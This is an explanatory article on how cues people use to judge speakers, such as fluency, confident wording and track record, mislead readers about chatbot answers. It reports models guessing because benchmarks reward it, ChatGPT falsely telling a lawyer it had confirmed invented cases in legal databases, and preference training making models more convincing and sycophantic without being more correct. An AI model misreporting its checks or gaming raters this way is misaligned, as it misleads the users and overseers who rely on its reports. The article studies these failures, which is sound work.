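# Why the cues people use to judge speakers mislead them about language models

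## How people decide whom to believe

People get most of what they know from others and can check only a little of it. To decide what to accept, they look at how a speaker talks, how sure and how friendly the speaker seems, and how often the speaker has been right. A language model is a computer system that learns from a large body of text how to continue a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are language models that developers have adapted to answer questions. The chatbots' answers carry many of the signs that mark a knowledgeable person. Psychologists and computer scientists study what happens when readers interpret those signs as they would in a person.

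In a small test in May 2025, described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered that he had completed "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave a title about algebraic methods and said the work was done at Harvard in 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave a third title and said MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001). Yet each title was plausible for Kalai's field, and each came with a university and a date, as a colleague's answer might. A reader who saw only one of the answers would find no sign that it was a guess. Researchers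 call such errors hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements that a model presents as fact.

### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) is an influential account of how people manage the risk of false information. Sperber and colleagues point out that other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't, so if competence were the only worry, we could benefit from believing almost everything we hear. The bigger worry is that speakers have their own interests, and a speaker does best by saying whatever will have the desired effect on the listener, true or false. If listeners had no defence against this, listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people do go on listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that they must adjust their trust well enough to benefit from communication on average. They call the set of mental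 checks people use to do this "epistemic vigilance" ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge").

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without hesitation, but they loosely keep track of where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody starts to weave about.

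Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal saying whether it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert took this to mean that the mind first accepts a statement and rejects it, if at all, only later and with effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure with statements that were informative when false, the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a good reply to the claim that people believe everything by default, but it also implies that people skimp on checking when an answer doesn't matter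 much to them.

Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both vary with the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints except when selling one. A track record helps people judge competence, and even three-year-olds consider an informant's past accuracy when choosing whom to believe.

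Judging each speaker separately on every topic and in every situation is hard work, though, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The correlation between the quick and the untimed judgements was 0.73 for trustworthiness, slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness. This shows that quick impressions are stable, but not that they are correct. Research on lying gives reason to doubt that they are, because people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training or when the liars are three years old.

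Listeners also check the content of what they are told. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up some related beliefs, and tends to notice if the sentence clashes with them. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor and know that medical training takes many years, and Lucy tells you that Gil is 22. You then have to revise either your belief about Gil's job or your confidence in Lucy. Sperber and colleagues call this coherence checking. It takes little extra effort, because understanding the sentence has already brought related beliefs to mind, but it can only draw on beliefs the listener holds.

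That limit matters for anyone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues posted papers online about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. They filled the papers with jokes, including thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April of that year Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. Unlike the errors in the dissertation titles, this one came from planted documents, but the result for the reader is much the same. Somebody with sore eyes after a day at a screen has no belief that conflicts with the claim that screens cause a rare eye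 condition. The mention of the Starship Enterprise would have revealed the hoax, but the answers that the magazine quotes leave it out.

The source checks have a different problem. According to Sperber and colleagues, people have them mainly because speakers may want to deceive, but a model that produces a wrong dissertation title has nothing to gain from it. A reader who asks "why would it lie to me?" will find the answer reassuring, but it has little bearing on the risk of error. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) argues that chatbots' humanlike qualities trigger much the same mechanisms as trust between people, including vigilance. If so, the important question is whether the features those mechanisms respond to carry any information when a model produces them.

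### What a cue is worth

Psychologists call an observable feature of a speaker or message a cue when people use it to infer whether the speaker or message is reliable. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models weigh conflicting reports, uses "epistemic cue" for any feature of a piece of information, or of its source, that is relevant to how much credence a claim should receive. The first definition covers what people do use, which can differ from what they should use. A cue's validity is how much more often it appears with true or competent statements than with false or incompetent ones. A cue that appears equally often with both has no validity, however strongly people respond to it.

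Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, expresses this numerically. It is also a fair first approximation of how people use advice. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, cites recent research in which a Bayesian model best explained how people decide how much weight to give an adviser's opinion.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 70% of the answers to some kind of question are right, whoever gives them. Suppose also that when people answer, 80% of the right answers are polished (fluent, well organised, specific) but only 30% of the wrong ones are, because people who don't know a subject tend to stumble over it. A listener hears a polished answer. The chance that it is right is

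$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{polished})=\frac{0.80\times 0.70}{0.80\times 0.70+0.30\times 0.30}=\frac{0.56}{0.65}\approx 0.86$$

The listener started at 0.70 and has good reason to move up to 0.86. An unpolished answer would have justified moving down to 0.40.

Now let a language model answer the same questions, with the same 70% right, and suppose that 98% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones are polished. The same calculation gives

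$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{polished})=\frac{0.98\times 0.70}{0.98\times 0.70+0.97\times 0.30}=\frac{0.686}{0.977}\approx 0.70$$

and the listener should stay put. What drives the result is the ratio between the two percentages. In people it is 80 to 30, so polish is 2.7 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. In the model it is 98 to 97, or almost exactly one.

| Out of 1,000 answers | From people | From the model |
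|---|---|---|
| Polished and right | 560 | 686 |
| Polished and wrong | 90 | 291 |
| Share of polished answers that are right | 86% | 70% |

A reader who applies the human ratio to the model's answers gives each of the 977 polished answers out of 1,000 a 0.86 probability of being correct. The reader expects about 135 of them to be wrong, but 291 are. So the reader overestimates the polished answers, and can't pick out the wrong ones because all 977 received the same probability.

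These two errors need different corrections. Telling the reader the true ratio would lower their belief to 0.70 and remove the overestimate, but right and wrong answers would still look alike. To tell them apart, the reader needs another cue that is valid for models, or an outside source to check against.

The example is simplified. Real readers combine several cues, and they may already have learned that polish means less in a chatbot than in a colleague. How much they have learned this is an empirical question. But the arithmetic shows that a habit that works well when people judge one another can fail badly when only the source changes.

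### How a language model produces text

A language model's wrong answers come out as well formed as its right ones because the same procedure produces both. The model takes the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again until the answer is complete.

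The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, explains why this works much better for form than for rare facts. The training text doesn't mark statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Spelling and punctuation follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear with enough text, but errors persist for facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to a program that learns to label photographs of pets. It can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes however advanced it was, because a photograph doesn't reveal a birthday.

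The dissertation titles fit this explanation well. The internet contains enough titles of computer science dissertations for a language model to learn what one sounds like, but Kalai's own may appear there only a few times.

Kalai and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. They compare producing valid text with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given piece of text is valid or an error. Any model that can produce valid text can also make this judgment, using the probabilities it assigns to text. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its misclassification rate, apart from some correction terms that are often small. Birthdays are an example of the arbitrary facts to which this applies. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays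 wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Track record, the cue that even small children use, can also mislead people about language models. Models seldom err on facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. People who test a chatbot on things they already know will often choose such facts, so they may overestimate how accurately it will answer the obscure questions they ask later.

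After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly towards answers that human raters prefer. They could in principle teach it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of models reward guessing. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

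OpenAI reported results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model looks slightly better, but it made nearly three times as many errors.

Later tests penalize guessing. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models without web search 6,000 expert-level questions and told them in advance that declining is better than answering wrongly. One question was about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the right answer is 24.8. Their grading examples include "28.0 million Btu per short ton" as a wrong answer and, as a refusal, a sentence saying that the exact value would need checking in a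 reliable table. Anyone who judges by how an answer sounds will prefer the wrong answer, which has a decimal place and a unit, to the honest refusal.

Models have become much more accurate since then, and they differ widely in how often they guess. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind the benchmark, found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest share it had measured. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, so about 72% of its attempts were right, close to the invented 70% above. Of the questions it didn't get right, it attempted 72.6%. The corresponding figure for Gemini 4 Argon is only 4% on the revised version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Developers can thus largely train models to decline instead of giving a wrong answer, at least on this test. These error rates overstate what users meet day to day, because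 the questions are harder than most of what people ask and many chatbots can look things up. Searching doesn't remove the problem, however, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search turns up nothing.

Kalai and colleagues note that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is likely to be right. Researchers use the term "model confidence" for the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. Users normally don't see that probability, so they estimate from the prose how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers call that estimate "human confidence".

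### Reliance, calibration and discrimination

Trust in a model influences whether people act on its answers, but doesn't determine it. Someone in a hurry may act on an answer they half doubt, and someone who trusts the model may still check because the stakes are high. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore treat trust as an attitude and reliance, which means acting on a model's answer, as behaviour. Overreliance is following the answer when it is wrong, as some lawyers did when they submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a model had invented. Underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right, which people may do because they overrate their own ability or once saw the model make a mistake.

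People can rely far too heavily on AI advice. In a study reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), access to AI advice cut the share of people who said "I don't know" from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Such a large drop probably means the advice was often wrong, so the study is better evidence of how readily people follow bad advice than of how often chatbots give it.

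Judging whether readers believe the right answers requires two measures, calibration and discrimination. A weather forecaster has good calibration if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on. For chatbot users, calibration is the match between how confident they are in a set of answers and the share of those answers that is correct. A forecaster has good discrimination if the days on which it rains get higher probabilities than the days on which it doesn't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the forecast is useless for telling wet days from dry ones. Readers have good discrimination if they are more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

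The reader in the Bayes example who carried over the human ratio had poor calibration and almost no discrimination. Learning the true ratio would have fixed only the calibration, leaving the reader like the forecaster who gives the same number every morning. Such a reader can only follow every answer and overrely on the 30% that are wrong, reject every answer and underrely on the 70% that are right, or check every answer, which avoids both errors but takes up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. So making people more sceptical of chatbots in general can improve their calibration without making them any better at telling which answers to doubt.

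### Three explanations

Researchers explain the misjudgements in three main ways. One explanation is that readers take polished text, which is easy to follow and confidently worded, as a sign of truth, whoever wrote it. Ibrahim and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They describe models as capable of "expert mimicry" through citations, structured responses and assertive phrasing, and warn that users confuse style with reliability. If this explanation is right, plainer or more hesitant wording should reduce the error even when readers know that a machine wrote the text.

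Another view is that readers misjudge the source. They respond to a chatbot as they would to a person, or they apply rules of thumb about machines that don't fit chatbots. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which a more conversational chatbot weakened people's usual belief that machines lack intuition, even when its information was badly wrong. On this view, the remedy would be for readers to better understand what a language model is, and the wording of any single answer would matter less.

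The remaining view is that people's caution mostly works. It builds on Sperber and colleagues' account, in which people watch for misinformation with little effort and look harder when they have a reason to. Its defenders expect users to trust chatbots less after seeing them fail, to check more when an answer matters, and to go wrong mainly when checking would take more effort than the answer is worth.

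## The view that polished language misleads readers

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had evidence that people take polished language as a sign of truth. Much of it comes from experiments in which researchers changed how easy a statement was to take in without changing its meaning.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read. Colour carries no information about geography, so the ease of reading must have swayed them.

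Psychologists call this felt ease processing fluency. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reviewed its effects on judgements of truth, trust and risk. They distinguish how easy a statement is to perceive, which depends partly on how long it stays on the screen, from how easy it is to understand.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and people tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect. Psychologists had mostly assumed that knowledge limits the effect, so that repetition would never persuade people who know the Pacific is the largest ocean that the Atlantic is. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. They also compared a model in which people search their memory first and rely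 on ease of processing only if they find nothing with one in which people can rely on ease before consulting what they know. The second model fitted the data better, though *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since reopened the question.

Coherence checking doesn't help users who know nothing about a subject. Fazio and colleagues' result suggests that it may sometimes also fail users who have the right belief, because they don't use it.

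These effects are easy to overstate. When Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies, repetition moved judgements by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely judgements spread). In Reber and Schwarz's experiment, colour moved them by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. A person can also show the effect without believing the statement, for example by moving from "definitely false" to "probably false".

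Nor is it foolish to treat ease as a clue. In 2010 Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach used Bayes' rule to work out when ease is a reliable guide to truth. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{easy})}=\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

Whether ease is evidence of truth depends on the first fraction on the right, which is the validity of ease as a cue. Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease is a reliable cue as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. If you half remember the year of a battle, the year that sounds familiar is probably right, because people who know the year all give the same one, while people who are mistaken give various others. The fraction is then above one, and favouring easy statements makes you right more often. A language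 model writes true and false statements in the same easy style, which moves the fraction towards one.

People can stop treating ease as a sign of truth when it no longer is one, at least in a laboratory. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood. The participants found this harder to learn when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. But they had a definite rule to learn. Chatbot users would have to learn that ease means almost nothing, which is harder to learn from answers that all read equally well.

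### Confidence

Listeners also tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more than a hesitant one, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works fairly well among people who all want the right answer, because the most confident person usually has the best evidence.

However, overconfidence can damage a speaker's credibility. In two experiments published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that people initially considered confident witnesses more credible. But when witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, those who had been sure of it lost more credibility than those who had been unsure, and could end up less credible overall. Tenney and colleagues concluded that listeners pay attention to how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

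This penalty reflects well on human listeners and gives human speakers a reason to hedge, but it protects chatbot users less well. Users can penalise an error only after they discover it, and they may never discover one about an unfamiliar subject. Penalising a chatbot also has little effect, because its tone stays the same until its developer changes it, whereas a witness whose mistake comes out in court will probably be more careful next time.

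### Honest non-signals

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, offers a general account of why cues that work between people fail with language models. A chatbot is fluent and helpful, and it has no personal interest in whether the user believes it. In a person, fluent speech on a hard topic suggests organised knowledge, help suggests goodwill, and having nothing to gain suggests honesty. Maynard calls the chatbot's versions "honest non-signals" because the model really has these features, but they lack the information they would carry in a person.

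Few customers believe a café sign that says its coffee is the best in town, so one might object that people already know how to discount claims that take little effort to make. Maynard replies that people discount advertising because they can see how little effort the claim takes. But a clear page on tenancy law looks as if it took expertise to write, even when a model produced it in seconds. People are also on guard with advertisers, who want something from them, whereas a chatbot earns no commission. And unlike an advertisement, which addresses everyone in the same words, a chatbot responds to the details of the user's situation, which would show attention and effort if a person did it.

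The reply that users can't see how little effort a chatbot's fluency takes looks like the weakest of these. Anyone who uses a chatbot for a week sees that it can write a page on any subject in a few seconds, and Maynard accepts that people could learn to discount its fluency just as they learned to discount advertising. But people may keep responding to a cue even when they know it is worthless. Maynard cites work by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which fluency still affected how true people judged statements to be, despite explicit warnings.

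The argument that fluent prose is uninformative because it is easy to produce also has a gap. A signal is informative when it is easier to produce if what it indicates is true. A fluent essay about a book is evidence that a student has read it, because students who have read the book can write one more easily than students who haven't. If both groups found it equally hard, the essay would not be evidence of reading, however much work it took. A language model's fluency is uninformative about its accuracy because the model can write fluent prose as easily with wrong facts as with right ones.

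Maynard writes that models don't experience uncertainty and so "do not naturally signal it". But Kalai and colleagues note that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is likely to be right. If developers tied the wording of answers to that information, confident wording would help readers judge how far to trust an answer, even though models could still produce it easily.

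Maynard presents the account as a hypothesis and says nobody has yet tested it directly. Maynard expects the effect to be strongest when users ask casual questions about subjects they don't know, and weaker when they have been warned, are comparing sources, or have repeatedly seen the chatbot fail.

### Familiar ways of checking a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) examines five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online and argues that each works badly on a chatbot.

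A layperson can't check a claim about particle physics but can often tell whether the writer sounds like a physicist. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call proficiency in the language of a field "interactional expertise" and distinguish it from the ability to contribute to the field. Among people, the two tend to go together because it is hard to learn the language of physics without learning some physics. Developers train a language model to produce text that resembles existing text, so it can acquire a field's language without the knowledge that usually comes with it in people.

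A reader could instead ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus thinks this helps readers reject bad answers but not accept good ones. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, ChatGPT replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that answer without knowing any philosophy, because two of the three names don't match. But a plausible answer deserves less trust from a chatbot than from a person, because people usually indicate whether they are reporting something or guessing, while Magnus argues that a chatbot's expressions of confidence or doubt vary independently of its claims.

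Readers can also test a source on what they already know and, if it passes, trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with an ordinary reference work, which is unlikely to become unreliable just where the reader's knowledge ends. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain the much-discussed argument from inductive risk quite well and then, in the same conversation, get wrong the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers call by that name. A reader who trusted ChatGPT on the second topic because it had passed on the first would have been misled.

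The two remaining methods are to rely on authority and to compare several sources. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models what people write and has no independent access to what they write about. Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. One of the lawyers who cited invented cases in 2023 had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

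Some of these examples are more dated than others. The philosophical ones come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2022 and 2023, and many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find. The claim about authority is the most dated. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page of research news, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A model's record of correct results in a field is a good reason to consult it about that field, whatever the model does or doesn't represent. The argument about style doesn't depend on any of this, since even a model that is usually right may write its rare errors in the same expert voice.

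Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, calls it "epistemia" when an observer can't tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge and accepts plausible language in place of truth (*What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Scientific American, 2026). Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but they based their justifications on patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts, past events and experience.

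That experiment tests how models judge, but epistemia is a claim about how readers judge. Two systems can reach the same verdict in different ways without anyone being misled, so evidence that polish misleads readers has to come from experiments on readers. Quattrociocchi also argues that a model can't know when it is hallucinating because it can't represent truth, which is hard to reconcile with the internal signals that Kalai and colleagues describe.

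### How training can reward polish

Before any user reads an answer, human raters have often shaped the style in which the model writes. In preference training, a developer shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. A common form of the reward model assumes that

$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

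where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

Raters can't always check the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being correct adds 1 point to an answer's score, because raters catch some errors, and that assertive wording adds 0.5. A wrong but assertive answer then scores half a point less than a correct but hesitant one, and the formula implies that raters will prefer the wrong one about 38% of the time. The correct answer still wins more often, so training does favour accuracy. But the model can also gain half a point on every question by sounding sure, including questions it can't get right. Once it sounds sure on every question, readers can't use its assertiveness to tell right answers from wrong ones.

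Several studies suggest that the way an answer is written can mislead the people rating it. In 2023 Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Maynard reports that Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and found that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

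A 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues comes closest to showing the whole process. They trained models on human preferences and gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 points on programming problems. The judges might have caught more errors with more time, but few chatbot users spend ten minutes checking an answer.

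The chatbots of those years often wrote as this account predicts. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes a study in which Purdue University researchers put 517 programming questions to ChatGPT. They found misinformation in 52% of the answers and wordiness in 77%, and attributed people's trust in the answers partly to their polite, well-spoken style. Length alone may also affect trust. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the explanations were no more accurate.

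Developers can also train in the other direction, and the AA-Omniscience results showed that some have. But the pressure towards pleasing answers remains. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer agreed more often with users' false beliefs. So preference training is probably one reason polish is an unreliable sign of accuracy, but it can't be the only one, since pretraining alone produces fluent errors.

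### Two tests on chatbot answers

In 2026 communication scientists at Radboud University, in the Netherlands, compared eloquent and curt chatbots that gave either correct or hallucinated answers. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that hallucinated just as highly as a curt one that answered correctly.

The tie between the two chatbots doesn't show that accuracy made no difference to users. Suppose, for simplicity, that fluency adds $f$ points to a chatbot's rating and accuracy adds $a$ points. The eloquent, wrong chatbot then gets $f$ points and the curt, correct one gets $a$, so a tie means that $f=a$. If users had missed all the errors, $a$ would have been zero, and the eloquent chatbot should have been rated higher unless eloquence had no effect either. More likely, users noticed some of the errors, but good prose made up for them in the ratings. That is still a bad outcome, since good prose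 doesn't make a false answer correct.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied confident wording in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They first had three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing a level of certainty. Human annotators sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak ("I think"), moderate ("it is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure"), and classifiers trained on those labels sorted the Llama models' phrases.

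Strongly worded answers were often wrong. Across languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's were incorrect, as were 39% of the larger Llama model's and 49% of the smaller one's. How well a strong phrase indicated a right answer depended on the model. In English, GPT-4o got about 81% of all questions right and about 89% of those it answered with a strong phrase. By the odds formula above, strong phrases were roughly 1.9 times as common among its right answers as among its wrong ones. For the larger Llama model the ratio was about 0.9, so a strong phrase was no sign that its answer was right. Both models wrote "I'm certain", but a user would have had good reason to heed such confidence only from GPT-4o.

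The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers, 45 each for French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Participants saw a question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
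|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often participants relied on a strong phrase | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The two multiplied together | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last row "overreliance risk". For the smaller Llama model, the same calculation gives 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

Models hedge more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but the extra hedging offered readers little protection. The bilingual participants gave less weight to a hedge in Japanese than to one in English, and they relied more on Japanese replies, whatever kind of phrase the replies contained. This is the most surprising result, because more hedging ought to make readers more careful. Attempts to fix overreliance by adding "I think" to answers will have to take the language into account.

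The percentages in the bottom row combine how people reacted to phrases about geography with how often models erred on exam questions. Participants never saw an answer, so the calculation assumes they would have relied on right and wrong answers equally often. In real use, people would also see the answers and might reject some of the wrong ones. Relying heavily on a strong phrase isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who followed every strongly worded English answer from GPT-4o would have been right on almost nine out of ten exam questions, which may be good enough for a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose. The models date from 2024, so their error rates are out of date, though people's responses to the phrases may have changed less.

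They also observe that people rely on a plain reply such as "The answer is..." even more than on one that includes expressions of certainty. Models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, so users normally get the plain reply. A chatbot can therefore sound confident just by leaving out the doubts that a person would probably have mentioned.

### Which part of polish does the work?

"Polish" covers several features, which these studies vary separately or all at once. Reber and Schwarz changed the colour of the letters, Fazio and colleagues repeated statements, and Rathi and colleagues changed a few words about certainty. A fluent chatbot differs from a curt one in length, friendliness, amount of explanation and ease of reading, so when the two tie, researchers can't tell which difference mattered.

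The features can even work against one another. A long answer full of technical terms may impress readers because it is hard to follow. Maynard's argument uses "fluency" to mean both the ease with which a speaker produces language and the ease with which a listener processes it. A physicist can talk fluently about string theory while most of the audience struggles to follow. If people trust the physicist anyway, they are inferring expertise, and the experiments on colour and repetition don't explain that trust.

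Confident wording affects readers in another way. The bilingual participants in Rathi and colleagues' study reacted differently to similar phrases in their two languages, which makes most sense if they were interpreting what a speaker of each language would mean. Explicit advice about how much to trust a model's phrases might correct that interpretation, whereas a vague feeling of ease may be harder to argue away.

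Ease of reading may also lose its effect when everything is easy to read. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people are swayed by how easy something feels compared with what they expected or have just been reading. In Reber and Schwarz's experiment, the same students saw both clear and faint statements. Someone who reads one smooth chatbot answer after another has nothing harder to compare them with. If Wänke and Hansen are right, ease should matter most when people compare a chatbot's answer with a clumsier human one, and it may explain little about how they judge answers within a long chat.

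Persuasion experiments raise a further difficulty for this view, because a model's content may influence people more than its style does. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the true position was not consistently more effective. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory.

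This may be weaker support than it first seems for the view that readers can't tell good answers from bad ones. Costello and colleagues point to evidence that models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts and arguments. If so, their participants weighed the evidence, as sensible listeners do, but went wrong because the model invented or twisted it, and plainer wording wouldn't have helped them much. Instructing the model to give only accurate information dramatically reduced how well it could promote conspiracy theories. Large changes of mind were also more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments.

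A chatbot's manner also has inconsistent effects. The Penn State study that McVerry describes found that a conversational style increased trust in misinformation. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave participants a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors. A conversational style isn't the same as politeness, so both results can be right, but together they show that a more pleasant chatbot doesn't always mislead people more.

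How credible a reply seems also depends on the reader. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, asked American adults to use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and then analysed the wording of its replies. Participants found positive and richly detailed replies somewhat more credible, but differences between the participants mattered more, including whether they accepted the scientific consensus, how familiar they already were with ChatGPT, and how old they were. Many Americans have firm opinions about climate change, so style may matter more on subjects such as tenancy law or geography. Even so, the wording of replies alone can't explain the effect of familiarity with ChatGPT, which comes from the reader's relationship with the source.

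## The view that readers misjudge what kind of source is speaking

If a reader's relationship with ChatGPT affects what the reader believes, the reader may be mistaken about what a chatbot is. Some researchers who hold this view think people treat a chatbot too much like a person, while others think people trust it because it is a machine.

In the Bayes example, which uses invented numbers, these two errors have very different effects. A reader who treats the chatbot as a person applies the human ratio, and so gives a polished answer a 0.86 probability of being right and a clumsy one 0.40. A reader who trusts machines may know that polish means nothing here but start out too confident, say at 0.95 when the model is right only 70% of the time. That reader gives a polished answer 0.95 and a clumsy one 0.93, and expects about 48 of the 977 polished answers to be wrong, when 291 are. Wording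 should therefore affect people who respond to a chatbot as a person much more than people who trust it as a machine.

### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described an early chatbot called ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here". When the program found no keyword, it replied with a phrase such as "Please go on".

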